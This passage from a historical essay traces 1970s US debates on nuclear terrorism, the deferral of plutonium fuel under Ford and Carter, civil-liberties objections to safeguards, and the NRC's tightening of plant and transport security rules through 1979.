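Jenkins set out many of the objections to his own view. He wrote that a group expecting the end of the world might not worry about losing supporters. A long campaign might brutalise a group's members, or they might want revenge for dead or tortured comrades. A group facing defeat might destroy what it could not have, as the Secret Army Organization, which fought to keep Algeria French, tried to do in 1962. People who regarded their enemies as less than human would be less reluctant to kill them in large numbers, and a group that had acquired a bomb without a clear plan would probably find a use for it.

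He also thought the problem of collecting would not affect every group. The Irish Republican Army saw itself as an army and had rarely taken hostages, so it might attack a prestigious military target without making any demand. Palestinian organisations had a political apparatus and international recognition, and they might gain from merely possessing a bomb. He named these groups as examples and had no information that any of them was seeking a bomb.

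Most of Jenkins's 1979 paper describes the world after a nuclear attack by terrorists. The CIA and the Defense Department had commissioned it for a meeting on the spread of nuclear weapons, and Jenkins explained that he was assuming such an attack to examine its effects. He still regarded its likelihood as a matter of speculation, though the paper's focus on the aftermath can give the impression that he had become more alarmed. Decades later, Jenkins and Lauder took opposite sides in *The Nuclear Terrorism Threat*, with Jenkins calling the danger overblown.

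Other writers doubted that terrorists were as restrained as Jenkins supposed. In 1976 Roberta Wohlstetter, who had written a well-known study of the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor, pointed to the massacre at Israel's Lod airport, where gunmen from the Japanese Red Army had fired into a crowd of travellers. *The Non-State Adversary* quotes her calling it "a careless slaughter of innocents" and suggesting that it might be an omen. The gunmen were serving a familiar political cause, so a limited aim did not guarantee limited killing. However, Lod's death toll was in the twenties, far below what a nuclear bomb could cause in a city.

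Blair, who had been an Air Force officer attached to the command that controlled the country's nuclear missiles and bombers, made a broader case with Brewer. They granted that nuclear terrorism was unlikely in the near future, but replied that nuclear war was also unlikely and the United States spent a large share of its income on keeping it so. Nobody had made a comprehensive effort to prevent nuclear terrorism, so its rarity depended on the restraint of terrorists, which governments did not control. Most public policies can improve through trial and error, but they saw no room for it here because one mistake might be a catastrophe.

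They also considered a motive that Jenkins's argument about publicity did not cover. A government might secretly sponsor terrorists to punish the United States, wreck its relations with the Soviet Union or start a war between the two. Such a sponsor would gain more from an explosion than from a threat, and nobody would need to collect a ransom or surrender the weapon. The sponsor could also supply money and expertise that an independent group lacked, but it would risk discovery. Jenkins expected victims to suspect a foreign government after any nuclear attack, whatever the evidence, and perhaps to threaten retaliation on suspicion alone.

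The shortness of the record supports Blair and Brewer. If the chance that a group would try to steal bomb material was one in ten every year, a period as long as the seven years on the government's list would still pass without an attempt almost half the time. Thirty years, roughly the length of the nuclear age by 1977, would pass without one only about one time in 24, so the record does count against a danger that high. But if the chance was one in a hundred a year, 30 years would pass without an attempt about three times in four. Sceptics who asked where the evidence was could therefore use the record to argue against a frequent danger, but it was too short to rule out a rare one.

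Jenkins's case was stronger than theirs because he could point to hundreds of conventional attacks in which terrorists had stopped well short of the deaths they could have caused, as well as to the absence of nuclear attempts. Those attacks gave him much more evidence about what most groups wanted. They are weaker evidence about an exceptional group, and one such group would be enough. Blair and Brewer argued that governments should assume that some fraction of terrorists, "however minute", would seek a nuclear capability.

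### Time to prepare

In practice, Jenkins disagreed with Blair and Brewer mainly about how much time there was to improve safeguards. Jenkins thought in 1976 that serious incidents might become more likely, but only gradually, as plants multiplied and knowledge spread, and that better safeguards could be ready before then. This was a reason to start early, and he had already urged the Californians to build safeguards while there was still time. Blair and Brewer thought that little stood in the way of terrorists who chose to act. Conditions at the plants partly supported their view. In January 1976 the NRC's own head of safeguards had not known whether existing plants could stop three outsiders, so for the moment the delay Jenkins expected depended on terrorists not wanting to steal material that they might have been able to take.

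Blair and Brewer complained that policy had concentrated on homemade bombs and neglected the theft or misuse of finished military weapons. They warned that stronger guards at either civilian plants or military sites might send terrorists to the other. Jenkins's view, by contrast, gave more importance to hoaxes, and therefore to accurate accounting of nuclear material and to people who could judge a threatening letter quickly.

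In his 1977 speech Jenkins compared the debate to theology. "Apocalypticians" believed that if something bad could be done, someone bad would do it, and they treated every minor theft as a sign. Disbelievers scoffed because nothing serious had happened. He called himself a "prudent agnostic" because he did not know whether terrorists would go nuclear but thought the consequences too serious for society to take the chance. He listed things that could change the odds, including a war in which governments used nuclear weapons, a simpler way to enrich uranium, and one successful case for others to copy. He said people like him argued for heavy security and for going slowly on decisions such as the use of plutonium as fuel.

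## Plutonium fuel, civil liberties and the decision to stop, 1974 to 1977

Jenkins's advice to go slowly on plutonium fuel conflicted with the plans of both the industry and the AEC. On 5 August 1974 the AEC's regulatory staff published a draft environmental statement of about 1,000 pages, in which they recommended letting power companies use plutonium in ordinary reactors. By the end of 1977 two presidents had turned against it, and the NRC had closed its proceeding without ruling on the plan. Opponents had made the danger of theft one of their main arguments, but the presidents mostly gave another reason.

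### What plutonium fuel was for

Mixed-oxide fuel blends plutonium oxide with uranium oxide, so that plutonium replaces some of the enriched uranium. The staff history in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Safeguarding a Domestic Mixed Oxide Industry Against a Hypothetical Subnational Threat* (1978) traces the idea to the start of the nuclear power industry, when power companies expected to recover plutonium from spent fuel. An AEC research programme that ran from 1956 to 1972 proved the technique, and the reactor makers Westinghouse and General Electric began their own programmes in 1967. Supporters expected recycling plutonium to stretch the uranium supply and reduce the need for enrichment.

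Recycling plutonium would have saved a modest amount of money. In September 1974 the NRDC, the environmental group that later petitioned the NRC over guards, estimated that it would cut the cost of reactor fuel by 10 to 15 per cent. Fuel made up less than 20 per cent of the cost of nuclear electricity, and nuclear plants would supply about 15 per cent of the country's energy in 1985. Multiplying the three figures gives a saving of less than half of one per cent of the nation's energy bill, a comparison that makes the saving look very small. As a share of the cost of nuclear electricity, it comes to 2 or 3 per cent. A power company would want that, but stricter security could use up much of it.

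### The case for not starting

The estimate comes from Speth, Tamplin and Cochran (1974), in *The Plutonium Decision*. Gustave Speth was an NRDC lawyer, and Tamplin and Cochran were the scientists who took the Builder memorandum to Congress in 1976. Their argument was partly about cancer, because they thought the government's limits on exposure to plutonium dust were roughly 100,000 times too lax. That claim was disputed, and the AEC was examining it separately. On the danger of theft, they relied largely on Willrich and Taylor, the Rosenbaum report and GAO's audit, but reached a different conclusion.

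They started from the premise that plutonium left in spent fuel would be safe from thieves for hundreds of years. The danger would begin when companies separated it and shipped it between plants, which nobody in the United States was doing commercially in 1974. The reprocessing plant at West Valley had closed in 1972, General Electric had announced that its new plant in Illinois might never work, and no large factory for plutonium fuel existed. Willrich and Taylor wanted the government to design safeguards before the industry grew, while Speth and his co-authors answered that the country could still decide not to have the industry.

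They doubted that any real government and industry would maintain adequate safeguards on the scale required, though they did not claim that such safeguards were impossible in theory. Using the AEC's projections, they expected about 1,000 reactors by 2000, with thousands of plutonium shipments. If there were 5,000 shipments a year and thieves had a one in a million chance of success with each, the country could expect one successful theft every 200 years. If the chance were one in 100,000, it could expect one every 20 years. Nobody in 1974 could have shown which figure was closer to the truth.

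The security record gave Speth and colleagues little confidence. One shipment bound for Missouri had ended up in Boston, and another, sent from one Californian city to another, had ended up in Tijuana, Mexico. They added that the New York police had failed to hold on to heroin they had confiscated. When the AEC proposed slightly stricter rules in 1973, Westinghouse called them "a move backward to the types of security practices in the Manhattan District era", meaning the wartime bomb project. Kerr-McGee, which made nuclear fuel in Oklahoma, saw no need for the rules because it knew of no sabotage that would justify them.

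They were careless with at least one figure. They wrote that the company at Apollo could not account for 100 kg, or 6 per cent, of the weapon-usable uranium it had handled. The weight is close to the AEC's finding, but the percentage is about ten times too high.

Opponents of nuclear power took some of their best material from a supporter, Alvin Weinberg, who directed the government's Oak Ridge laboratory. He wrote in *Science* in 1972 that "we nuclear people have made a Faustian bargain with society". In return for unlimited energy, society had to provide vigilance and institutions that lasted far longer than those it was used to. He compared these requirements with the "military priesthood" that guarded nuclear weapons, and in a later paper he suggested an international authority modelled on the Catholic Church. Weinberg thought the bargain worth making, but his opponents quoted him to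 show what it would require.

### Could it be guarded at modest cost?

The AEC agreed that existing safeguards were not good enough for plutonium recycle. Its staff listed possible improvements, among them heavier shipping containers, a federal security force, background checks on workers, and fuel factories built next to reprocessing plants so that little plutonium would travel by road. They also suggested "spiking" the plutonium with strongly radioactive material so that thieves could not safely handle it. The AEC had a "high degree of confidence" that some combination of these would work, and saw no reason to delay approval while it chose one.

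Its critics had good reason to object to this order. Several of the measures needed action by Congress or changes in how power companies were organised, and studies of some had only just begun. Spiking could make the fuel much more expensive, so a promise to consider it did not show that the industry would accept it. If the AEC approved recycle first, it would have to negotiate over security with companies that had already built their plants.

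Willrich and Taylor gave a more careful answer. They believed a well-designed system could keep the risk of theft at "very low levels" at a small cost, but wrote that no practical system could offer complete assurance and that an unannounced nuclear explosion in the United States would remain possible. The NRDC replied that they never said how many thefts, or how many explosions, would be acceptable. The two sides disagreed less about the facts than about how safe the system had to be. Speth and his co-authors wanted it to be "essentially infallible", a standard no human institution meets, including the military's own weapons stores. Willrich and Taylor would accept a small risk in exchange for the energy. On the separate question of whether the government would build the system Willrich and Taylor described, the audits and the companies' letters supported the NRDC's side.

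### What the guards would do to everyone else

The AEC's preferred improvements included more police powers, which opponents argued would be harmful even if they worked. In a chapter on the subject, Speth and his co-authors had reported that the Texas state police kept files on opponents of nuclear power, and that during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war the AEC had issued shoot-to-kill orders to the people in charge of making, moving and storing atomic weapons.

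Russell Ayres made the fullest version of this argument in a law review article, *Policing Plutonium* (1975). He argued that once plutonium was in circulation, each restriction on civil liberties would seem reasonable because the alternative might be the loss of a city. Judges would not want to be responsible for blocking a search for a bomb. He concluded that civil liberties had to be considered in deciding whether to allow plutonium fuel at all.

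Ayres began with the workers. In 1974 Congress allowed the AEC to reserve certain jobs for people whose "character, associations, and loyalty" it had investigated. The agency had not yet written rules under this power, so Ayres looked at Kerr-McGee's plant in Cimarron, Oklahoma, where workers had to take lie-detector tests and the company moved those who refused to menial jobs. Examiners asked workers whether they belonged to the union, had ever talked to newspaper reporters, had taken part in "anti-nuclear activities" or had had an affair with another employee.

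The example was powerful, but it did not show quite what Ayres wanted, because Kerr-McGee had introduced the tests without plutonium recycle and without any federal rule requiring them. The questions also reflected the company's dislike of critics more than concern about theft, since having an affair or talking to a reporter is no sign that someone will steal plutonium. They did show how easily an employer could use security as cover for something else. Kerr-McGee had also told the AEC that it could see no threat to justify stricter protection.

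Ayres expected the government to use informers and wiretaps outside the plants. The Rosenbaum report had urged the intelligence agencies to infiltrate groups that might try to obtain nuclear material, while the AEC's draft statement did not mention surveillance. The Supreme Court placed almost no limits on informers. Judges had refused none of the 816 applications for wiretap warrants in 1971, and only five of 860 in 1972. A federal court had accepted a warrantless wiretap on the Jewish Defense League, an American group, because its activities had provoked Soviet threats against Americans in Moscow. Ayres thought nearly any plot to steal plutonium could justify a warrantless wiretap on the same grounds.

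Ayres worried most about the days after a theft. Detectors of the time could do little to find well-packed plutonium at a distance, so police would have to enter buildings and search cars. The Fourth Amendment normally requires a warrant that names the place to be searched. But in *Camara v. Municipal Court*, a 1967 case about housing inspectors, the Supreme Court had approved warrants covering whole areas after weighing the public need against the intrusion. Ayres wrote that the need to find a hidden bomb would always outweigh privacy. He also expected curfews, detention without normal legal protection and perhaps martial law. If the government had only a few hours to find the bomb, he thought its methods would "approach the establishment of tyranny".

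A 1969 law required federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major decisions, and Ayres argued that under it the AEC should also study the effects on civil liberties. He admitted that this reading of the law was novel. He also wanted the AEC to consider spiking, and sites that combined reactors with fuel plants, because these measures required less intrusion, though they cost more.

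### Answers to Ayres

The NRC's staff held a conference on the argument and wrote a chapter in reply. They agreed that protecting a plutonium industry would shift the balance between individual rights and government power, but thought the shift would be small for workers. Fewer than 41,000 people would need a clearance if it were required of everyone with possible access to plutonium, and about 21,000 if it were required only of those in a position to help a theft. In the fiscal years 1970 and 1971 the government had carried out nearly 670,000 full background investigations. The staff also noted that airlines already searched passengers, with the approval of the courts, that firms handling precious metals searched their employees, and that nobody had to take a job in the plutonium industry.

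These numbers are a better response to fears of a mass security state than to the Kerr-McGee case, where the harm came from the questions asked. For cases like that, the staff had more useful suggestions, including criteria based on reliability rather than conformity, and the right to a hearing and an appeal for anyone refused a clearance.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's staff dropped the Rosenbaum report's advice on surveillance. They described a system of barriers, alarms, guards and material accountancy that was meant to work without advance warning, so it would not depend on spying. They also noted that the courts had so far resisted extending warrantless wiretaps to domestic threats, and cited a later ruling in the Jewish Defense League case that Ayres had used. But they conceded that the commission could not stop other agencies from watching whomever they chose. This was a large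 concession, because the FBI, the CIA and the Army had recently been caught spying on lawful dissidents.

The reply was weakest on searches after a theft. The staff said that existing plans did not include widespread searches of private homes, and suggested that the Attorney General or the President should have to approve any such search. That would not reassure someone who thought any president would approve. The staff could not rule out abuses, and they accepted that courts might set aside the usual warrant requirements. During the Boston hoax of 1974, the government had sent a search team without declaring martial law, but it had no evidence that material was missing, whereas Ayres was writing about a confirmed theft.

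Ayres's argument did not overcome the staff's strong point that a theft from existing military stocks would cause the same emergency. Stopping plutonium recycle would reduce the number of places a thief could steal from, but it would not remove the need to plan for a theft. By 1976 the argument had moved beyond law reviews. That April the board of the American Civil Liberties Union resolved to oppose the licensing of any energy plant that involved violations of constitutional rights, and asked for a statement on civil liberties before any licence was granted.

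### The proceeding stalls

The AEC had expected to publish its final environmental statement by about mid-1975 and to choose particular safeguards within a year after that. The NRC took over the matter on 19 January 1975, and the next day it received a letter from the President's Council on Environmental Quality. The council praised the quality of the draft but called it incomplete, because the AEC had not analysed in detail the possible effects of a theft or compared different ways of preventing one. Some 40 per cent of the roughly 100 letters from the public raised safeguards.

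In May 1975 the commissioners announced their provisional view that they should not decide on plutonium fuel until they had weighed the costs and benefits of alternative safeguards. They received more than 200 comments. In November they decided that the staff would finish the volume on health, safety and the environment and write a separate one on safeguards, with public hearings on both before any decision.

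The first volume appeared in August 1976 and was mostly favourable to recycle. The staff found no important difference in safety or health effects between using plutonium and leaving it in spent fuel, and thought recycle would probably be cheaper. They put the net value of the recovered fuel at $18 billion between 1976 and 2000, most of it late in the period. They were still working on the safeguards volume in the spring of 1977. If regulators had treated theft as a detail to settle after approval, as the AEC proposed in 1974, the NRC might have reached its decision before the White House took up the subject.

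### Ford's pause

President Ford ordered a review of nuclear policy in July 1976. His advisers were concerned mainly about other countries. India's test explosion in May 1974 had used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had helped build for peaceful purposes. Several governments now wanted their own reprocessing plants, and Congress was working on laws to restrict American nuclear exports.

*Nuclear Policy*, a secret memorandum that September from Scowcroft, Cannon and Lynn, gave Ford four choices, from leaving policy alone to opposing reprocessing everywhere. It mentioned both theft by terrorists and diversion by governments. It also said that commercial reprocessing had stalled at home because companies were unsure about the economics, the safeguards and the rules. Recovering plutonium was useful, they wrote, but not crucial to nuclear power for at least 10 to 20 years. A plant at Barnwell,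 South Carolina, had already cost its private owners about $270 million, and helping to demonstrate reprocessing on a commercial scale would cost the government more than $1 billion by 1985.

Most of the advisers, including the State and Defense Departments, preferred the third choice, which was to allow reprocessing only if its supporters could clearly show that it was safe, secure and worth the money. This would help in negotiations, because countries such as South Korea, Pakistan and Iran could no longer complain that the United States wanted to deny them something it was doing itself. Ford approved the third choice.

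On 28 October, five days before the presidential election, Ford announced in his *Statement on Nuclear Policy* (1976) that the United States would no longer treat reprocessing as a "necessary and inevitable step". He would delay its commercial use until the uncertainties were resolved, and he asked all countries to stop exporting reprocessing technology for at least three years. He said that avoiding the spread of weapons had to come before economic interests. He mentioned terrorism only in a passage on physical security, where he called the American system effective but in need of improvement.

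### Carter's deferral

Jimmy Carter had already come out against reprocessing during the campaign. According to *The Carter Administration and the Evolution of American Nuclear Nonproliferation Policy, 1977–1981* (2002), this helped his standing with environmentalists, while he assured the industry that he did not oppose ordinary nuclear power.

Early in 1977 he received support from a panel sponsored by the Ford Foundation (unrelated to President Ford), managed by the MITRE Corporation and chaired by Spurgeon Keeny, an arms control specialist. The panel concluded that plutonium recycle offered little economic benefit and would make the spread of weapons harder to control, and that the United States should defer it. Two of its members could then bring this reasoning directly into the new government. Harold Brown became Carter's defence secretary, and Joseph Nye took charge of policy on the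 spread of nuclear weapons at the State Department.

On 7 April 1977 Carter announced that the United States would "defer indefinitely" the commercial reprocessing and recycling of plutonium. He cited the serious consequences of proliferation and "strong scientific and economic evidence". The Barnwell plant would get no federal money or encouragement for its completion. He also slowed the breeder programme. But he did not ask France and Germany to close their existing plants. According to a newspaper report of the time, *America moves to limit nuclear fuel*, he would only urge them not to sell such plants abroad.

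Ford's decision was less final than Carter's, although the two are often treated as the same. The nuclear engineer A. David Rossin, in an essay published by PBS, wrote that Ford's wording left him free to go ahead at Barnwell if he won the election and resolved the licensing and safeguards problems, whereas Carter presented his position as final and meant other countries to follow it. Keeny, in *Plutonium Reprocessing Twenty Years Experience (1977-1997)*, called the deferral a distinct break with the accepted view that plutonium was the key to cheap nuclear power. He was defending his own panel's advice, but the AEC's 1974 draft shows how firmly the government had held that view only three years earlier.

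The NRC, an independent agency, did not have to follow the president. It asked for public comments, consulted the administration and ended the proceeding on mixed-oxide fuel in December 1977. It also ended its reviews of related applications, including those for Barnwell and for a Westinghouse fuel factory in South Carolina.

### Theft, proliferation or cost?

Fear of proliferation did most to produce the presidential decisions, and both presidents gave it as their main reason. It also explains why they wanted to stop rather than only improve security. Ford's answer to terrorism was better guards and international cooperation, which would have allowed an American plutonium industry to go ahead. But better guards at an American plant would not prevent a foreign government from using its own plant to make weapons. American restraint might help prevent that if it made other countries more willing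 to do without reprocessing, though Ford's advisers doubted that it would have much effect on France, Germany or Britain.

India's test took time to have this effect. The AEC recommended plutonium recycle eleven weeks after the explosion, and Ford did not order his review for another two years. By then Congress was pressing for export controls and other countries were trying to buy reprocessing plants, which made the danger more immediate.

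Economics mattered mainly because it made stopping easy. The NRC's staff thought that recycling plutonium would probably save money, so cost alone was no reason to forbid it. But the saving was small, and no existing reactor needed recycled plutonium to run. Ford and Carter could both promise more nuclear power in the same speeches in which they postponed the use of plutonium fuel. This would have been much harder if the industry had already depended on it.

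The theft warning had its effect earlier, in the regulatory process. It delayed a decision that the AEC was ready to make in 1974 and that was still open in 1977. It also gave opponents an argument that applied within the United States, where nobody expected the government to secretly divert civilian plutonium. The effect of the delay is uncertain. Barnwell was still unfinished in 1977, so even a quick approval would have put little plutonium into circulation by then, though it would have given more companies a reason to invest and to resist a change of policy.

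The NRC's staff published their unfinished safeguards volume as a technical report in May 1978. They had little doubt that enough money and effort could protect a plutonium industry with near-absolute certainty, but they left open whether the public would accept the cost and the intrusion. The commissioners did not endorse the conclusions, and the hearings where the NRDC and the industry would have contested them never took place.

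## How the rules on guarding nuclear material were tightened, 1970 to 1980

Dropping plutonium fuel left private companies with the plutonium and highly enriched uranium they already held. In 1976 about 99 per cent of this material was at plants that were licensed by the NRC and did, or might do, government work. The AEC wrote its first rules for guarding such plants in 1970 and had tightened them by 1974. The NRC tested the plants in 1976 and strengthened the rules again in 1979. Over the decade the regulators came to rely less on accounting for the material and more on guards and barriers. They also began to ask whether a company could stop a thief as well as whether it had followed the rules.

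### Locks and patrols, 1970

GAO traced the first rules on physical protection to a licensee's failure in the mid-1960s to account for a large amount of material, evidently the Apollo case. The rules took effect in July 1970 and covered licensees with more than 5 kg of certain kinds of uranium or plutonium. A company had to use the material only inside a protected area and put someone in charge of who went in. When the material was not in use, the company had to keep it in a locked container or building and either install an alarm or send a guard or watchman past at least every four hours.

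Until then, licensees had made such security decisions themselves. A company that chose patrols over alarms could leave a store of nuclear material unwatched for nearly four hours, and in 1972 GAO's auditors opened one in less than a minute. The rules also did little to stop a dishonest employee, since they did not require companies to search people leaving.

### Searches and alarms, 1973 to 1974

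The AEC proposed stricter rules in February 1973, and they were in force by the spring of 1974. The proposal required licensees to search every person, package and vehicle that entered the protected area or left a place where they kept the material. The AEC's own contractors only had to make people "subject to search", and GAO asked the AEC to treat both groups alike or justify the difference.

By 1977, according to OTA, the rules required a plant to have at least two barriers around the material, coded badges for everyone allowed in, alarms on emergency exits, and armed guards in uniform. Staff at two separate stations had to watch the alarms day and night, so that attackers who seized one station could not stop the other from calling for help. The company also had to make arrangements with the local police. The threshold for plutonium had fallen from 5 kg to 2 kg. Several of these requirements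 dealt with faults that GAO's auditors had found in 1972.

Two further requirements were meant to prevent theft by employees. A company had to make its safeguards staff independent of its production managers, who might prefer not to stop work over a discrepancy, and at least two people had to watch every transfer of material. OTA called it "probably an overstatement" to say that these controls were meant to prevent theft by two employees working together. Nobody had rigorously tested the controls at working plants, and much depended on how inspectors and companies interpreted the rules.

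### Why the accounts were not enough

The NRC still required accurate records and limited the uncertainty in them. OTA calculated that, under these limits, a factory handling 600 kg of plutonium a year could keep the uncertainty to about half a kilogram in each accounting period. At a large reprocessing plant handling 15,000 kg, it would be about 75 kg. If a thief took an amount equal to half the uncertainty, the chance of an alarm was only about one in five, compared with one in 20 when nothing was missing.

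OTA thought the limits might be strict enough to reveal the loss of a bomb's worth of material at the small plants of the 1970s, but not at the large ones the industry planned. Even at the small plants, that depended on companies meeting the limits, and in March 1976 the heads of the NRC and ERDA learned that several plants had chronic trouble doing so. The worst problems were at plants that processed large quantities for the government.

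The government published figures on missing nuclear material in August 1977, after the National Security Council decided that it could. GAO's *Reconciliation of Special Nuclear Material Unaccounted For* (1978) cited earlier GAO findings that measurement techniques were too weak and physical security too loose. GAO's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Security Programs* reported that thousands of kilograms had gone unaccounted for at major commercial plants since 1955. That total is a poor measure of missing bomb material because the legal term "special nuclear material" includes low-enriched uranium. GAO concluded that guards and barriers mattered more because the accounts were so imprecise.

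Material accounting could still help investigators find where a loss had occurred, and perhaps reveal an employee who was taking a little at a time, but it could not stop a theft in progress. When the NRC and ERDA set up a joint task force on plant security in 1976, they told it to leave accounting out. Better measurement would take years, and might not improve protection at all at plants that handled a lot of material.

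### Trucks and aeroplanes

Nuclear material was easiest to reach during shipment. In an April 1974 audit, GAO judged the protection of shipments inadequate, and by then a carrier had sent one to the wrong country. The rules OTA described in 1977 required companies to send significant shipments door to door by truck, without stopping to transfer other packages. Each truck needed a driver and a guard, plus either an escort vehicle with two armed guards or a specially built body that was hard to break into. An armed guard had to watch whenever workers moved the material from one vehicle to another.

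The company could no longer send such quantities on passenger aircraft, and it could not send plutonium by cargo aircraft until the NRC was satisfied that a safe container existed. If the convoy had no radio-telephone, the crew had to telephone every two hours. At 50 miles an hour, hijackers who struck just after a call could be 100 miles away before the next one was due.

In 1976 ERDA decided to carry its own material, including the highly enriched uranium it sent to private fuel makers for naval reactors, using a system the government had developed some years earlier for nuclear weapons. The trailers could delay well-equipped thieves for an hour or more, and the crew could immobilise them so that nobody could tow them away. Armed couriers kept in constant touch with a control centre in Albuquerque, New Mexico, which tracked every shipment and had a list of the police forces along the route.

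This put most of the traffic under federal control, because private companies owned very little of the material on the road. In *Physical Security During Transportation* (Edlow and Rudolph, 1976), two managers at a nuclear transport company complained that the government was "quietly taking over" this part of the business. They expected so little private traffic to remain that no company could justify keeping its own secure trucks and guards. The NRC was about to advise Congress against federal guards at private plants, but it had no comparable objection to federal guards on the road.

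Smaller shipments received less attention. In *Federal Actions Are Needed To Improve Safety and Security of Nuclear Materials*, GAO (1979) found that the rules for amounts just under the threshold were inadequate, since a thief could combine several such shipments. In 1979 the NRC issued interim rules to protect trucks carrying spent reactor fuel from sabotage. A recent study had suggested that an attack on a shipment in a crowded area could spread dangerous radioactivity. The NRC acted before researchers had confirmed the study's estimates, and explained in *Physical Protection of Irradiated Reactor Fuel in Transit* that confirmation would take some time.

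### Testing the plants, 1976

An inspector checking compliance goes through a list to see whether the fence is the right height, the lock is of an approved type and the guard carries a gun. A plant can pass on every point and still fail to stop a theft. Suppose the walls and doors would delay a gang for 20 minutes, the police need 30 minutes to arrive, and the guards on duty are too few to hold out. The thieves would escape ten minutes before the police arrived. The inspector would discover this only by working through what would happen if a particular gang attacked.

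The NRC's 1976 review tested 15 plants against one dishonest employee and a gang of three outsiders. A theft counted as successful once the thieves had the material and no guards or police were fighting or closely chasing them. The results are in NRC and ERDA's *Joint ERDA-NRC Task Force on Safeguards* (1977), the public version of a report finished in July 1976.

The companies were generally complying with the rules, but the reviewers wanted improvements at all 15 plants. The most common faults were in controlling who could reach the material, in searching people at the exits, and in the response of guards and police. At the end of May, after some repairs, seven plants still fell short. Four could stop only the employee, one could stop only the outsiders, and two could stop neither. The reviewers thought this was partly because nobody had told the companies what kind of attack they had to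 defeat.

Joint teams applied the same test to three of ERDA's own sites. All three could defeat outsiders who had no help, but none could be relied on to stop outsiders who worked quietly with an accomplice, because the detection equipment was too poor. One site could not reliably stop a single employee from taking a significant amount of material. ERDA soon made repairs, but the result still counted against the idea that material would be safe simply because the government guarded it.

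### Erwin

The reviewers went first to Erwin, Tennessee, where Nuclear Fuel Services made fuel from highly enriched uranium. They arrived on 13 January 1976 and had been back twice by 20 February. According to National Public Radio, workers there left the uranium area on an "honor system", without being searched. The rules, as OTA described them a year later, required everyone leaving such an area to be searched. If the radio report was right, the company either was breaking the rules or had found some leeway in them.

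James Conran, who had reviewed the safeguards regulations for the NRC, told a House subcommittee in July 1977 that there had been more thefts and suspected thefts than the public knew. According to his lists, the Erwin plant had an unexplained shortage of 74 kg of highly enriched uranium in the 1960s, slightly more than the 67 kg he gave for Apollo. He noted that the regulations had changed afterwards and that "Congress came unglued". He also listed two men seen and heard trying to breach the Erwin fence with a twelve-foot plank in the spring of 1974, a strike by the plant's guards that September, and two people who got through the fence in February 1975 before an infrared beam detected them.

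Smith, the NRC's head of safeguards, had his staff review all 51 of Conran's allegations. Thirty did not involve nuclear material. Investigators at the time had concluded that nobody stole anything in those at licensed sites, which would include the intrusion at Erwin. Only 11 allegations concerned missing or misplaced material of a kind that could be used in a bomb. In five of these, someone had recovered the material or investigators believed workers had accidentally thrown it away. Four others involved amounts far too small for a weapon. The staff could not explain the remaining two, the shortages at Apollo and Erwin.

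Smith's count makes a hidden series of large thefts look unlikely, though his staff relied mainly on old files, some of them obscure. The trespassers at Erwin may have been after scrap metal or nothing in particular. The infrared beam worked in 1975, but alarms and fences could not settle the older question of where the 74 kg had gone, and by the late 1970s nobody expected the plant's old accounts to settle it either.

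### Robbers or soldiers?

Carl Builder, who had written in January 1976 that he could not judge whether the plants were safe, directed the joint task force that spring. The task force distinguished between two kinds of attack. The existing rules were suited to the first, a "professional armed robbery" by two or three people with pistols, rifles or shotguns, who would rather threaten than kill and would give up if their own lives were in serious danger. The second, a "determined violent assault", would come from trained people with automatic weapons and few inhibitions about killing, who would stop only when close to defeat.

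The task force cited a study of 4,478 attacks, bombings, kidnappings and similar incidents, which gave the number of attackers in 1,271 cases. One person acted alone in 58 per cent of these cases, and groups of more than six accounted for 2.5 per cent. The task force doubted that these figures showed much about nuclear theft, because in elaborate crimes gangs were as large as the job required. It had no evidence that any group was planning to steal nuclear material, and found no sign of a black market in it.

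It nevertheless recommended that plants prepare for violent assaults and for conspiracies among employees, and described this as a judgement about prudence. It also said there was a limit to what a company could do, because almost any place in the country would be vulnerable to groups much larger than six or weapons much heavier than automatic rifles.

At the time a typical plant had fewer than six lightly armed guards on duty, and the new level of protection might require 10 to 12, with better weapons and protected positions. Under the companies' plans, some plants would have watchtowers, vehicle barriers and up to three fences. One company suggested filling the rooms with smoke during an attack, covering the floors with the slippery liquid that police used against rioters, and coating the containers in foam that set hard.

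Many managers disliked the idea. They believed that fighting off trained attackers was the government's job and that a fortified factory would damage the company's image. Several said they might give up the work. The law also did not clearly allow a guard to shoot at thieves who were escaping with nuclear material and no longer threatening anyone. Even trespassing at a nuclear plant might not be grounds for arrest if the trespasser had no criminal motive.

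### What it would cost

The task force estimated that meeting the higher standard at 14 plants would cost $20 million to $25 million for construction and equipment, plus $10 million to $15 million a year, about four-fifths of it for salaries. An average plant would spend about $1.5 million at the start and perhaps $900,000 a year. These figures were rough because the companies had prepared their plans in a hurry, and most had planned for one dishonest employee rather than a conspiracy.

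Private firms then held about 34,400 kg of the most highly enriched uranium. The yearly cost works out at $300 to $440 per kilogram of that stock, or 2 to 3 per cent of the highest price GAO quoted for uranium in 1973. This supports Willrich and Taylor's claim that good protection would be cheap, at least for the industry as it was. But a small firm might find $1.5 million hard to raise, while a company working for ERDA could often pass the cost on. About 60 per cent of the total was at plants that worked largely for the government.

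The government was also slow to pay for security at its own sites. For fiscal year 1975, the agency in charge of them asked for $27 million to improve physical security at its contractors' plants, and the White House budget office approved none of it. GAO found that budget cuts had left many of the problems unfixed.

### Clearances

Guards and walls offer little protection if one of the guards is working for the thieves. Conran's list included a known criminal who joined one company's guard force and later took part in a robbery, and a former employee of a nuclear fuel company whom an acquaintance with a criminal record had asked to help steal uranium. Smith's staff treated incidents like these as rumours or suspicious activity, but the incidents explain why the task force wanted background investigations for people in key jobs.

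Congress had given the AEC authority for such clearances in 1974, and the task force asked the NRC to begin within six months. The proposal faced the objections about privacy and employment that Ayres and others had raised, and the NRC sent it to a hearing board. In March 1979 the commissioners were still waiting for the board's recommendation. Until a clearance programme was in place, some companies might have to provide escorts for uncleared workers who entered the most sensitive areas. The NRC adopted the clearance rules in late 1980, more than 13 years after the Lumb panel had asked the AEC for something similar.

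A clearance investigation can reveal debts, a criminal record or a false name, but it cannot show whether an employee will later decide to steal. The task force therefore insisted that no plant should depend on clearances to stop a single thief, whatever his position. It was willing to rely on them against conspiracies among senior managers and security staff, because no practical arrangement of locks and cameras could fully protect a plant from the people who controlled them.

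### The rule of 1979

The NRC proposed its upgraded rule in July 1977 and a revised version in August 1978. On 16 March 1979 two of its office directors, Robert Minogue and William Dircks, asked the commissioners to approve a final text. The NRC later released their paper to a campaigner (Felton, 1982).

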